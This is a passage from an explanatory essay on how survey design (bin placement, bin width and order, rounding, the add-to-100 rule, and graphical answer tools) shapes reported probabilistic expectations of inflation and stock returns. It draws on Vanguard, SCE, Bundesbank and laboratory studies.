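| 8 | −4% to 4% | 40% → 25% | 34.5% → 26.6% |
| 6 | −8% to 8% | 60% → 33% | 68.5% → 58.9% |

The answers always moved toward the equal split, although the first change was only weakly significant. A fourth scale, with 14 bins, raised the probability of the range between −2% and 2% to 20.5%. Implied means hardly changed in any of the four groups, and the implied standard deviation rose significantly only on the six-bin scale, to 4.89.

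These results suggest that the disaster probability may also depend on the choice of bins. When inflation was above 7%, a rate between −2% and 2% was unlikely too, and people gave it a higher probability when it was divided into more bins. If the Vanguard survey split its bottom bin into losses of 30% to 40%, 40% to 50% and more than 50%, respondents would probably give those three bins a higher total probability than they now give the single bin.

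### Does the effect survive other settings?

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, put two of the altered scales into its monthly household survey in June 2022, when German inflation was 7.1%, and received 4,094 usable answers, more than 1,300 for each scale. Moving the scale up four points cut the probability respondents gave to deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%, and this time the result was highly significant. The 14-bin scale raised the probability they gave to inflation between −2% and 2% by 54%, compared with 57% in the US.

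Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, reanalysed the experiment with a method that compares whole distributions instead of their means and standard deviations. The method splits the difference between two distributions into a part due to location and a part due to spread. The reported distributions moved as Becker and colleagues had predicted in their preregistered plan.

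Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) asked students in a Frankfurt laboratory about quantities such as the sum of ten dice. Accurate answers raised the students' chance of winning €10, but the position and width of the bins still strongly affected the mean and standard deviation of their answers. Some students then saw two of the ten dice before answering again, and others saw six. This information improved bin answers less than it improved the answers of students who named values instead. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that the cut points limited the improvement.

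In the American experiment, Becker and colleagues found little sign that the scale mattered less to people with more education, more financial literacy or knowledge of the Federal Reserve's inflation target. An earlier study by Glas and Hartmann found that even professional forecasters use only slightly more bins when the bins become half as wide, so their measured uncertainty drops. The choice of bins may therefore also affect the answers of Vanguard's clients, although they are wealthier and follow markets more closely than most people.

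### Which explanation fits better

The equal-split explanation predicts the right direction of change, but its simplest form, in which everyone starts by spreading their 100 points over the whole scale, implies too high a chance of deflation. In the blend formula, the changes in the table of central bins require a weight of between 32% and 53% on the equal share. Five of the ten bins on the SCE scale are for deflation, so even a weight of 32% would give deflation at least a 16% chance, whereas people gave it 9.3%.

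The habit of using about six bins suggests that people pick out the part of the scale that seems plausible to them and then spread their points over the bins there, without paying enough attention to how wide the bins are. A Vanguard respondent who considers a crash plausible may therefore assign it a probability that depends partly on how many other bins she uses.

It is less clear whether people also learn something from the scale. The lowest scale did not significantly change answers to the next two questions, as it should have if it had persuaded people that deflation was a real possibility. In the group that saw the SCE scale, only one person in 101 said that prices would fall. In each of the four shifted groups, 93 to 95 people out of just under 100 still expected inflation, including the group that had just given deflation a 36% chance. Point forecasts did not differ significantly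 between the groups either. But with only about 100 people per group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and the differences for the group whose scale was four points lower were close to significant on both questions.

Becker and colleagues see one piece of evidence against a purely mechanical pull towards the centre of the scale. Such a pull should be equally strong in both directions, but the scale that was 12 points lower moved the mean much further than the one that was 12 points higher. People who weigh the scale against what they already know might well respond unequally, because one of the scales is further from their prior beliefs. However, this comparison relies on the lowest scale, whose mean is partly an artefact, and the four-point shifts show no such asymmetry.

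A hint should carry more weight when it comes from someone who knows the subject. The American respondents knew that the researchers worked at a German university, while the German households were answering their own central bank. Shifting the bins by four points reduced the probability respondents gave to deflation by 37% in the US and 48% in Germany. I would expect a larger effect in Germany if respondents treated the bins as a hint, but the countries, dates and samples also differed, so I wouldn't read much into the gap.

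The Vanguard survey's cut points reflect the historical record of stock returns, so a respondent who infers from them that a fall of more than 30% is rare but possible has learned something true. Her answer would become more accurate, but it would be a worse measure of what she believed before the survey.

### Keeping the scale or moving it

Bins that suit one period may not suit the next. The SCE has used the same bins since it began. Between 2017 and 2019, respondents assigned an average probability of less than 7% to the top bin, inflation of 12% or higher. In March 2022, the average was more than 20%. Because that bin has no upper limit, the answers don't show how high respondents thought inflation would go.

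A fixed scale measures changes in expectations correctly only if its bias stays the same. Suppose that answers lie a quarter of the way from people's true beliefs to the centre of the scale, roughly as in the American experiment. On a scale centred on zero, a household that expects 2% inflation would appear to expect 1.5%. If its expectation rose to 8%, it would appear to expect 6%. The measured rise would be 4.5 points instead of six, because the bias grew from half a point to two points. If the household came to expect deflation of 2%, it would appear to expect deflation of only 1.5%, and the bias would change sign.

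Moving the scale can also change the measured expectation when households' beliefs stay the same. If the survey re-centres its bins on 4% while the household still expects 8%, the measured expectation rises from 6% to 7%. In the German trial, households that saw the scale four points higher had an average implied mean of 7.28%, compared with 6.72% for the others, and an implied standard deviation of 1.89 instead of 2.18. A central bank that made this change for all households at once would have reported that expected inflation had risen by about half a point and that households had become more certain. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn about such spurious changes in measured uncertainty in *Measuring inflation expectations*, the published version of their experiment.

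The US SPF has changed its bins several times, including in 2014, and left the resulting breaks in its series. A survey can measure the size of a break by showing half of its respondents the old bins and the other half the new ones for a while, and then use the difference to link the two series. Estimates are somewhat less precise while both sets of bins are in use.

Re-centring the scale closer to what households currently expect improves their individual answers. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2023), in *Households' Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes*, report that a scale built for low inflation forces households in a high-inflation period to give probabilities that contradict their own point forecasts. Two large randomised experiments from the same research programme (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025, *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*) confirmed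 the improvement.

A more radical solution is to centre each person's scale on the point forecast they have just typed, as the Turkish central bank's survey does. Nobody then has to decide when to move the scale. Becker, Dürsch and colleagues tested this for inflation. Bin answers agreed with point forecasts more often, more of them had a single peak, and people used the open-ended bins significantly less. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2024) registered a further trial, *Personalized Response Scales in Inflation Expectations Surveys*, which builds the scale from the lowest and highest rates that each person thinks possible, much as Dominitz and Manski had done for income.

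The better agreement comes partly from centring the scale on each person's own forecast. If people drift towards the centre, their implied mean will end up close to their forecast whether or not they thought hard about the bins. Personal scales also don't solve the width problem. If Dan typed any forecast that came into his head and spread his points equally, his implied mean would match his forecast perfectly, but his implied standard deviation would depend only on how wide the researchers had made the bins.

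The Vanguard researchers have good reason to keep their scale as it is. Disaster probabilities are comparable across respondents only if everyone sees a cut point at −30%. A fixed scale also suits returns better than inflation, because returns are always measured from the market's current level and the middle bin is wide enough for most forecasts in good years and bad. Even after the tariff announcement of April 2025, the average probability in the bottom bin was only 12%, up from 6%. New cut points can't have caused that rise, since the bins didn't change. If respondents shift their answers a little toward an equal share for each bin, the true rise was slightly larger. With a weight of 10% on the equal share, a reported rise of six points corresponds to a rise of 6.7 points in what people believe.

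Unequal bins can also add a second peak to a respondent's distribution, whether or not the scale moves. One American respondent gave 10% to inflation of 2–4%, 15% to 4–8%, 45% to 8–12%, and 30% to anything higher. These probabilities have a single peak, but the first bin is half as wide as the second. Per percentage point, the probability falls from 5% to 3.75% before it rises again, so the distribution has two peaks, probably by accident. The same thing happened in 112 of the 1,279 American answers. Becker and colleagues recommend equal widths for this reason, and because respondents put extra probability in narrow bins. On the SCE scale the narrow bins are near zero, which can make households look more confident of low inflation than they are.

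### Which end of the scale comes first

The SCE lists its highest inflation bin first, and the Bundesbank lists its lowest first. If people assign too much probability to the first bin they see, or run out of points before they reach the last, the order will affect the answers. The Vanguard survey randomizes the order, so researchers can test for such an effect.

Giglio and colleagues checked whether the order of the bins affected one of their main findings, that people who think a crash is more likely also expect lower returns. Across all responses up to June 2020, each additional percentage point of crash probability went with an expected one-year return 0.212 percentage points lower. The slope was −0.208 when the low bins came first and −0.217 when the high bins came first. The standard errors were 0.010 and 0.012, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

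The online appendix to *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* repeats the analysis for the period up to February 2020, before the pandemic crash, but one of the slopes it reports is probably a copying error, so the comparison up to June 2020 is the one to use. The appendix gives a slope of −0.153 with the low bins first and −0.217 with the high bins first, a gap that would mean order matters a good deal if it were real. The −0.217 and its standard error are identical to the figures for the period up to June 2020. The −0.217 is also hard to reconcile with the slope for both groups together, which is −0.156 but should be around −0.185 if each order accounts for about half the answers.

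Bin order could still affect the disaster probability even though the slopes are similar. If seeing the crash bin first led everyone to add two percentage points to it, the average would rise by two points and the slope would stay the same. The slope would flatten only if the effect stretched the answers, adding more to high probabilities than to low ones, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out only a stretch of more than about a fifth. Bin order can't have affected the expected returns in this comparison, because respondents typed them before they reached the bins.

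Randomising bin order keeps averages comparable across waves even if order affects answers, because each wave contains a similar mix of the two versions. But a change in one person's answer between waves might partly reflect a change in the order she saw. Giglio and colleagues control for bin order when they compare the same person's answers across waves.

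## The rule that answers must add to 100, and what rounding and zeros mean

A bin question accepts any set of numbers that are zero or more and add up to 100, so the answers form a probability distribution over the bins. For a Vanguard respondent whose answers are p₁ to p₅, from the lowest bin to the highest, this means that every pₖ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ = 100.

Answers that add to 100 can still be strange. An investor who has just forecast a return of 12% can put all 100 points on a loss of 10% to 30%. Another can put 50 on a crash, 50 on a gain of more than 40%, and nothing in between. Dan's answer of 20 points in each of five ranges also adds to 100, although he has no view. A total of 100 doesn't show that the answers agree with the point forecast, have a plausible shape, or reflect anything the person believed before reading the question.

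The rule can also change what people report. Suppose a respondent starts with 10, 30, 80, 20 and 10, which add up to 150. If she cuts every answer by a third, her disaster probability falls to 6.7%. If she takes all 50 extra points out of the middle bin, it stays at 10%. A researcher who sees only the final numbers can't tell that she corrected them.

### The fifth answer follows from the other four

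Once a respondent has filled in four bins, arithmetic fixes the last one. This matters when researchers put the bins into a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several variables. Giglio and colleagues relate the percentage of each person's Vanguard portfolio held in stocks to the bin probabilities. With all five bins, the regression would be

stock share = a + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + b₃p₃ + b₄p₄ + b₅p₅.

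The five probabilities always total 100, so adding 1 to every b and subtracting 100 from a leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore fit equally well. The usual solution is to leave out one bin, and Giglio and colleagues left out the middle one. The last column below shows their coefficients recalculated, by subtraction, as if they had left out the second-lowest bin instead.

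| Bin | Coefficient, middle bin dropped | Coefficient, −30% to −10% bin dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Below −30% | −0.215 | −0.043 |
| −30% to −10% | −0.172 | (dropped) |
| −10% to 30% | (dropped) | 0.172 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.040 | 0.212 |
| Above 40% | 0.058 | 0.230 |

Each coefficient is the difference in stock share that goes with moving one percentage point of probability from the dropped bin to the bin in that row. Moving ten points to the crash bin goes with a stock share about 2.2 points lower if they come from the middle bin, but only 0.4 points lower if they come from the bin next to the crash bin. The crash coefficient is therefore five times as large in one column as in the other for the same investors, and it means little unless the reader knows which bin was dropped.

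Because answers must add to 100, points added to one bin must come out of another. In the Vanguard data, the variance of the middle bin across responses is 529, while the variances of the other four bins add up to 423. This can happen only if the four outer bins tend, on balance, to rise and fall together. Respondents who give more to losses therefore often give more to large gains too, and much of the variation is in how many points people put outside the middle bin.

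### What contradictions reveal

The New York Fed chose bins partly because threshold answers can contradict each other, but researchers can also use those contradictions to spot faulty answers. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, cites two rates of contradiction. In Dominitz and Manski's income survey, 22 of 437 people (5%) gave contradictory answers, such as a higher probability of earning above a high threshold than above a lower one. In a study of retirement income by Dutch researchers, about 30% did. If those respondents had seen bins and a running total, their answers would have added up to 100 and researchers could not have counted how many were confused.

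Gouret used another kind of contradiction to find uninformative answers. The data come from three rounds of the Survey of Economic Expectations, conducted between July 1999 and March 2001, that asked about $1,000 invested in a stock fund for a year. People first named the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth. The interviewer used the midpoint to choose one of five lists of thresholds, then asked for the percent chance that the investment would be worth more than each threshold on that list.

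Suppose someone says the lowest possible amount is $950 and the highest is $1,050. The midpoint is $1,000, and the first threshold on the matching list is $900. Since that is below her lowest amount, she should put the chance of ending up above $900 close to 100%. Gouret accepts anything from 90% to 100% as consistent, because some people use "lowest" loosely. An answer counts as uninformative if it misses this range by 40 points or more, which means 50% or lower.

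The test works only when the first threshold is outside the person's own range or at one end of it, which was true for 878 of 1,231 people. Of these, 240 gave uninformative answers. Among the 240, 150 answered 50, 49 gave another multiple of ten such as 20 or 30, and 17 gave another multiple of five such as 15. Researchers who distrusted only the 50s would have missed more than a third of the uninformative answers.

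Gouret concludes that at least 65% of the 50s carry no information. In this sample of 1,231, the share was 70% in the first round, 67% in the second and 56% in the third. The share is a minimum because the remaining 50s came from people whose first threshold was inside their own range, where 50 could be a good answer. Every 50 that Gouret could test was bound to fail because the consistent answers were all near 0 or 100.

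If two answers contradict each other, one of them is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. For most of the people Gouret could test, the first threshold was $1,000, usually because they had said that a stock fund could not possibly lose money over the year. A 50% chance of a gain seems more sensible than that. Some of them may have misunderstood the question about the lowest amount and then given 50% as their real estimate.

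The 2008 Health and Retirement Study directly asked people who gave a 50% chance of a rise in the stock market whether they meant that a rise and a fall were about equally likely or that they were unsure about the chances. Of 3,399 people, 2,124 (62%) said they were unsure. This share is close to Gouret's estimate, and it doesn't depend on comparing two answers.

Removing uninformative answers can change a study's findings. Gouret fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each person's answers and compared the means with the standard deviations. In the 1999 round, differences in standard deviation accounted for 11% of the variation in means among the 247 people whose answers Gouret could classify. Excluding the uninformative 50s raised this share to 43%, and excluding all uninformative answers raised it to more than 60%. Gouret interprets the relationship among people with informative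 answers as a sign that they price risk in the same way.

Much of that relationship probably comes from the method. If the first threshold is a return of zero, an informative answer has to be close to 100%. A bell curve with a 90% chance of a positive return has a mean 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so a larger standard deviation requires a larger mean. The comparison shows how much a few hundred doubtful answers can matter, but it is weak evidence that investors agree about risk.

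In a question about a single event, an answer of 50 percent can mean that the respondent has no idea. Bin questions have no equivalent answer. A Vanguard respondent with no idea can't type 50 in all five boxes, because the answers must add to 100. She might type 20 in each box, put everything in the middle bin or invent something plausible, but a person with a real view could also give any of these answers.

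### Rounding to fives and tens

People also round the probabilities they have in mind. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied every percent-chance question in the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. The table shows the answers to two of those questions about a stock fund over the next year.

| Answer | Chance that the fund rises | Chance that it falls by 20% |
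|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| 0 or 100 | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| 25 or 75 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Other multiples of 10 | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| Other multiples of 5 | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| Any other number | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| No answer | 15.7% | 1.9% |

Almost everyone used a multiple of five. Nearly one answer in five put the chance of a 20% fall at 50%, although the US market lost more than 10% in only about 15% of the years from 1927 to 2014. Many of these people probably meant 50% as "I don't know".

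One answer can't show how much a person rounds, because 30 could mean exactly 30 or something as loose as "between 20 and 40". Giustinelli and colleagues therefore look at all of a person's answers, an average of 107 per person. They analyse the ends of the scale (below 25 and above 75) separately from the centre, and they also separate questions about health, personal finances and the economy. To conclude that someone rounds to the nearest five in one part of the scale, they usually need two answers there that are multiples of five but not of ten.

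Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. The 5 and the 85 show that she rounds to the nearest five at the ends of the scale, while the 30 and the 60 suggest that she rounds to the nearest ten in the centre. They replace each answer with an interval that should contain her true belief: 2.5 to 7.5, 25 to 35, 55 to 65, and 82.5 to 87.5. They prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because a narrow interval may leave out her true belief, while a wide one only loses precision.

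About half of respondents rounded less at the ends of the scale than in the centre, and about 5% did the opposite. People with more education or higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, and people over 80 rounded more.

The published Vanguard figures fit this pattern. For four of the five stock bins, the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the answers are all multiples of five. For the crash bin, the median is 3 and the 75th percentile is 8, so some people use finer numbers for rare events. Researchers could apply the interval method to people who answer repeatedly, since someone who completes four waves types 40 bin probabilities.

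In a bin question, rounding one answer affects the others. Suppose Emma has the beliefs in the first row of the table below. If she rounds to the nearest five, her answers still total 100. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she gets 0, 10, 70, 10 and 0, which total 90, so she must add ten points somewhere. In the table, she adds them to her largest answer. The last column uses the same value for each bin as Dan's example.

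| | Below −30% | −30% to −10% | −10% to 30% | 30% to 40% | Above 40% | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma's beliefs | 4 | 11 | 69 | 12 | 4 | 18.4 |
| Rounded to fives | 5 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 18.9 |
| Rounded to tens | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 12.3 |

Rounding to tens removes her disaster probability and a third of her measured uncertainty. Rounding may also distort professional forecasters' answers. Forecasters who report very small variances often make much larger errors than those variances imply, and Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, link this to rounding. After correcting for it, they find higher uncertainty about inflation, output growth and unemployment in both the US and the euro area.

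### Zeros and single-bin answers

The share of Vanguard responses that give a crash no chance is probably well above a quarter. As a check on their results up to February 2020, Giglio and colleagues kept only the disaster probabilities between 0.1% and 10%, which left 21,117 of 38,646 responses. At most a tenth of all responses over the 21 waves, or about 4,640, were above 10%. Even if all of those came before March 2020, at least a third of the responses up to February 2020 must have been zero or nearly zero.

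Taken literally, a zero means that the person is certain there will be no crash and would pay nothing for insurance against one. Some investors may think this way about the next 12 months, but rounding is a simpler explanation for many of the zeros. Crashes of this size happened in 3.7% of years, and anyone who rounds that to the nearest ten will type 0.

Rounding doesn't so easily explain why a tenth or more of responses put 100 in the middle bin. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would type 100 only if they believed the chance was at least 95%. Only very coarse rounding could turn the historical record into a single-bin answer. Rounded to the nearest 50, the historical shares become 0, 0, 50, 0 and 0, and the easiest way to make them add to 100 is to change the 50 to 100. In each wave of the Health and Retirement Study, only 4% to 6% of people answered every question with 0, 50 or 100,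 so coarse rounding probably accounts for only some of the single-bin answers.

People may also put 100 in one box because they are rushing, since that is the quickest way to make the total reach 100. Researchers with the individual data could check whether people who do this also finish the survey fastest and give a single-bin answer for GDP. Purely random carelessness can't be the main explanation for differences in reported uncertainty, because up to February 2020, stable differences between people accounted for 57% of the variation in the implied standard deviation of stock returns. But a stable habit of rounding or rushing would produce the same pattern as a stable belief, and in the Health and Retirement Study, about 80% of people stayed in the same rounding category or moved to the next one between successive waves.

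Excluding the zeros and the answers above 10% steepens the relationship between crash fears and expected returns, with the slope up to February 2020 going from −0.156 to −0.235. Because both groups are excluded together, this doesn't show whether the zeros or the high answers flatten the slope.

### When people have a range in mind

Some people may have no exact probability to round. An investor might think the chance of a crash is between 2% and 10% and have no reason to prefer any number in that range. Manski describes such a person as holding a set of probability distributions instead of one. A bin question makes her choose one of them, just as a question asking for a point forecast makes an uncertain person choose one outcome.

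Manski and Francesca Molinari tested how common rounding is by asking 552 members of the RAND American Life Panel for their chance of living to 75, and then whether their answer was exact or they had been "rounding or approximating". Of the 552, 264 said their answer was exact and 288 said it was not. Of those 288, 248 said they had a range in mind, which averaged 17.6 percentage points wide. The experiment was small and concerned survival, which people may have thought about more than stock returns, but it suggests that many rounded answers reflect vague beliefs and not just a wish to keep things short.

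If beliefs about crashes are similarly vague, a respondent who reports a 4% disaster probability in one wave and 8% in the next may not have changed her mind, because both numbers could lie within the range she had all along. Such movements would tend to cancel out in an average of 2,000 people. But if bad news led most of them to choose a number nearer the top of their range, the average would rise even though nobody's range had changed.

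Surveys could let people answer with ranges. Manski suggests asking for "a particular value or a range of values, as you see fit", which would allow someone who knows nothing to say "0 to 100 percent". This works well for a single event, but Gouret expects it to be harder for a quantity such as a stock return, which needs a series of ranges. For the Vanguard bins, an investor might give 2–10%, 5–20%, 60–80%, 5–15% and 0–5%. The lower ends add up to 72 and the upper ends to 130. At least one distribution fits the ranges if the lower ends total at most 100 and the upper ends at least 100, so the screen would need ten boxes and two running totals.

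## Bar charts and other graphical ways of answering

The shape of an answer is hard to see in a column of numbers, so many surveys add a picture. In the Vanguard survey, respondents type numbers into boxes and a bar chart beside the boxes displays them. Other surveys let respondents answer through the picture itself, by placing balls, beans or chips, each worth a fixed amount of probability, in bins, or by dragging bars or a curve with a mouse. Researchers often call all of these methods "graphical", although they solve different problems.

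A live chart can reveal mistakes that the running total does not. Suppose Ben accidentally types his 15 into the highest bin and 85 into the middle one. His answers add up to 100, so the software accepts them. With the bin values used for Dan, his implied mean becomes 16% instead of 2.5%, and his disaster probability falls from 15% to zero. He might notice the mistake if he saw a bar at the wrong end of the chart.

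A bar chart is less helpful to people who struggle with percentages, because they have to type some in before the chart shows anything. Placing balls in the ranges turns the task into counting, and if people must place all 100, their answers always add up to 100%. Some surveys save time by using only 20 balls, each worth 5%. Respondents then can't report a 3% chance of a crash, or the historical frequency of 3.7%, because any probability they give must be zero or at least 5%.

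Dragging a curve is quicker but can limit the shapes people can draw. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, respondents name the lowest and highest inflation rates they think possible, then use two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta curve, a flexible curve between two limits. A beta curve can't have a small hump at −40% and a larger one around 14%, so Ben couldn't show his beliefs about stocks this way.

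Even a chart that only redraws typed numbers could encourage people to make the picture look tidy, with one central hump and matching sides. This would be a particular problem with uneven bins. If every bin gets a bar of the same width, a chart of historical stock returns has a bar for 30% to 40% that is only a fifth as tall as the middle one, although the two bins are nearly equally likely per percentage point of return (1.4% and 1.6%, respectively). An investor who adjusts her answers until they look like a bell would be matching a shape that depends on the cut points. The average Vanguard answers are lopsided, with twice as much probability below −10% as above 30%, so any pull towards symmetry isn't strong enough to hide people's views.

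### When researchers know the right answer

It is hard to tell whether a picture helps people report their beliefs, because nobody else can see those beliefs. *Elicitation from different perspectives* (2022), an article on a statistics blog, adds that the question itself may lead people to construct a belief they didn't have before. Some researchers get around this by showing everyone the same information and calculating the correct answer from it.

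An online experiment with 619 adults compared a graphical way of answering with typed answers. Participants watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 appear, one every 0.6 seconds, representing imaginary ping-pong balls drawn from a large bag. They then predicted the results of another 100 draws from the same bag. One randomly chosen group clicked to place 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one for each number. Another group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and typed the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. The remaining groups typed an average or a range.

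The researchers read the same seven values off the distributions that people had built with balls. These values were exactly right 49% of the time and had an average error of 0.94, compared with 26% and 2.09 for typed values. Changing the order in which the numbers appeared, which should not matter, moved the typed values by an average of 1.2 and the values from the balls by 0.4.

Much of the gap came from confusion about the typed questions. Only about 40% of the people who answered them gave seven values in a possible order, each at least as large as the one before. Even their average error was 26% larger than that of people who placed balls. But when the researchers averaged the answers across people, the two methods were equally accurate. A survey that reports only averages would therefore benefit from using balls mainly because it would discard fewer answers.

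The experiment can't show that the chart caused the improvement, because people who placed balls had a chart, a set of bins and a simpler question, while the others had none of these. A group that typed ten percentages into ten boxes would have separated the effect of the chart from that of the bins. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, make a similar criticism of earlier research in which building a distribution seemed to make people less overconfident.

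The balls did worse in a larger experiment with a similar design. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, showed about 3,600 people the results of 100 made-up local elections, each for about half a second. The results came from one of four distributions, two symmetric around a vote share of 50% and two lopsided with a mean of 67%. Each participant then answered in one of five randomly assigned formats. The main analysis uses the roughly 60% who passed two attention checks.

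The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average answer and the true distribution, summed over all four distributions. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The last column comes from a separate survey, taken before the 2020 election, that asked 500 people about Donald Trump's share of the vote.

| Format | Error | Median time | Standard deviation for Trump's vote share |
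|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, lowest and highest values, then probabilities for the two limits | 0.28 | 170 seconds | 5.4 points |
| Median and quartiles, with a chance to correct them | 0.65 | 200 seconds | 7.5 points |
| 100 balls in bins | 0.91 | 199 seconds | 13.1 points |
| Most likely value, then chances of a share below 40% and above 60% | 1.31 | 149 seconds | 17.9 points |
| The same with 45% and 55% | 1.48 | 157 seconds | 16.3 points |

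The best format, which uses no picture, follows a proposal by Manski and resembles the income questions that Dominitz and Manski asked in the 1990s. People made errors with the balls mostly on the lopsided distributions, where they placed them too close to 50%. This looks like the pull towards the centre of the scale that Becker and colleagues found with typed answers, so drawing the distribution doesn't seem to remove it. The balls also made people look very unsure about Trump. Spreading about 18 of the 100 balls evenly from 0% to 100%, and placing the rest as the best format implies, would be enough to raise the standard deviation from 5.4 to 13.1.

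The comparison somewhat favors the formats that collect only a few numbers over the balls. Leemann and colleagues fitted a beta curve to every set of answers, and the true distributions were also beta curves, so the assumed shape correctly fills the gaps between those few numbers. It would fill them wrongly for a belief with two peaks, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the balls would be more suitable there. The five formats also differ in wording and in the ranges they ask about, so the results can't isolate the effect of the picture.

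### Changing only the tool

To isolate the effect of a tool, researchers have to keep the bins and the question the same. An experiment in June 2022 with 372 people compared four tools this way. One group typed a number for each bin, and another moved a slider for each. A third used Click-and-Drag, which lets people place points with the mouse and joins them into a curve. The last group adjusted a ready-made bell curve with three handles, similar to the one on the forecasting website Metaculus. Everyone copied 24 target distributions with 7, 15 or 30 bins, in either 45 or 15 seconds, and earned up to 20 cents for each perfect copy.

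People who dragged a curve copied the targets most accurately. Their lead over those who typed was 0.59 standard deviations, or 0.32 after the researchers excluded people who made little effort on more than three screens. The lead grew with the number of bins, and the Vanguard survey has only five. The test also favours drawing because the targets were drawings, whereas someone with a vague worry about a crash has no picture to copy.

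The same people then gave their own beliefs about the highest temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, using 31 bins. Among those who answered, 6.7% of the typing group and 8.5% of the slider group put all their probability in one bin, but nobody who dragged a curve did. So at least some single-bin answers depend on the tool. Filling 31 boxes is tedious, and people may stop after one. But a curve makes a hill easier to draw than a spike, so dragging one may add uncertainty that a person doesn't feel. The people who dragged a curve gave the correct bin an average of 5.7%, compared with 4.6% for those who typed. An equal split across the bins would give it 3.2%.

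A worse problem with the ready-made bell was that 19.6% of the people who used it on the temperature question never moved it. The researchers dropped these answers, but in an ordinary survey an untouched bell would look like a considered forecast.

People give different answers with balls than with sliders, even when the bins are identical. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared the two in ten studies with 14,553 people. In most studies, people saw a set of numbers, such as the fuel economy of 50 cars, and then tried to reproduce its distribution. Answers given with balls were generally more accurate, but results were mixed when most of the true values were in the low bins. People using sliders more often started at the lowest bin, and they put too much there.

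One of the studies, with 1,787 people, tested this explanation by reversing the order of the sliders. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the cumulative probabilities people reported and the true ones.

| True distribution | Balls | Sliders, usual order | Sliders, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low values, long tail of high ones | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Mostly high values, long tail of low ones | 19 | 22 | 18 |

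People did worse with sliders in their usual order than with balls when most values were high, and worse with sliders in reverse order when most values were low. The tools differed by only about three points, though, and people missed by around 20 points with either. In another of the studies, with 1,573 people, uneven bins also made answers slightly less accurate, increasing the largest gap by about two points on average across the two tools.

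Typing probabilities into boxes is more like using sliders than placing balls, since people fill in one bin at a time from a list. Vanguard respondents may therefore also start at the top and give too much probability to the first bin they see.

Sliders may also lead people to give higher percentages. When the polling company YouGov asked people to estimate percentages, those with sliders gave substantially higher answers than those with text boxes in all but one comparison. In a bin question, sliders can't raise every answer because the answers must add up to 100%, so they would presumably raise the answers for the bins people fill first.

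Surveys in developing countries often ask people to distribute beans across ranges drawn on a sheet of paper. In an experiment in India, Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011), *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries*, varied the number of beans, the order of the questions, and whether the ranges were fixed in advance or based on the respondent's own answers. Answers changed very little, though more beans and more fixed ranges improved accuracy, which supports the case against using only 20 balls. Every version used beans, so the experiment did not test whether they work better than numbers.

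### Does a narrower drawing mean a better forecast?

A drawn distribution also shows how confident a respondent is, without a separate question. Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, tested whether people who draw narrower distributions make smaller errors. In the main study, 249 people each answered five questions with a point forecast or estimate of a quantity such as petrol prices, film takings or the unemployment rate. Then 120 of them distributed 100 points over nine bins centred on their own forecast, while the other 129 typed a range and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. If someone put more than half their points in one bin, the software split that bin into smaller ones. With a similar feature, the Vanguard survey could distinguish Anna from Clara.

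Rothschild ranked the answers to each question by the width of the distribution and by the size of the error, with both ranks running from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. Moving from the narrowest distribution to the widest was associated with a rise of 0.231 in the error rank. The rise was 0.151 for typed ranges. For stated confidence it was 0.035, which was indistinguishable from zero.

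People who drew narrower distributions tended to be more accurate, but width explained only about 5% of the variation in error ranks. The advantage over typed ranges is uncertain, because the gap between the two correlations, 0.231 for drawings and 0.151 for ranges, is only 1.4 times its standard error. When Rothschild compared each person's answers with that person's other answers, the correlations were 0.260 for drawings and 0.233 for ranges. The drawings took longer, averaging 13.1 minutes for the five questions compared with 7.6 for the ranges.

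People who drew their distributions were still overconfident. The middle 80% of their distributions contained the true answer only 58% of the time, about the same as the 60% for typed ranges. In the ping-pong experiment, the middle 80% of the balls covered about 82% of the true distribution on average, but those participants had seen the numbers a minute earlier, and remembering a distribution is probably easier than judging how wrong a forecast might be. Rothschild's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of drawing, because one group saw bins and the other didn't.

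### The live chart on its own

None of these experiments tests whether adding a live chart changes the probabilities people type into bins, and no other published study seems to have done so. The Vanguard chart may prevent errors, encourage tidy shapes or make no difference. Tools for turning experts' beliefs into probability distributions are difficult and expensive to evaluate, and *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), gives this as one reason they are not more widely used.

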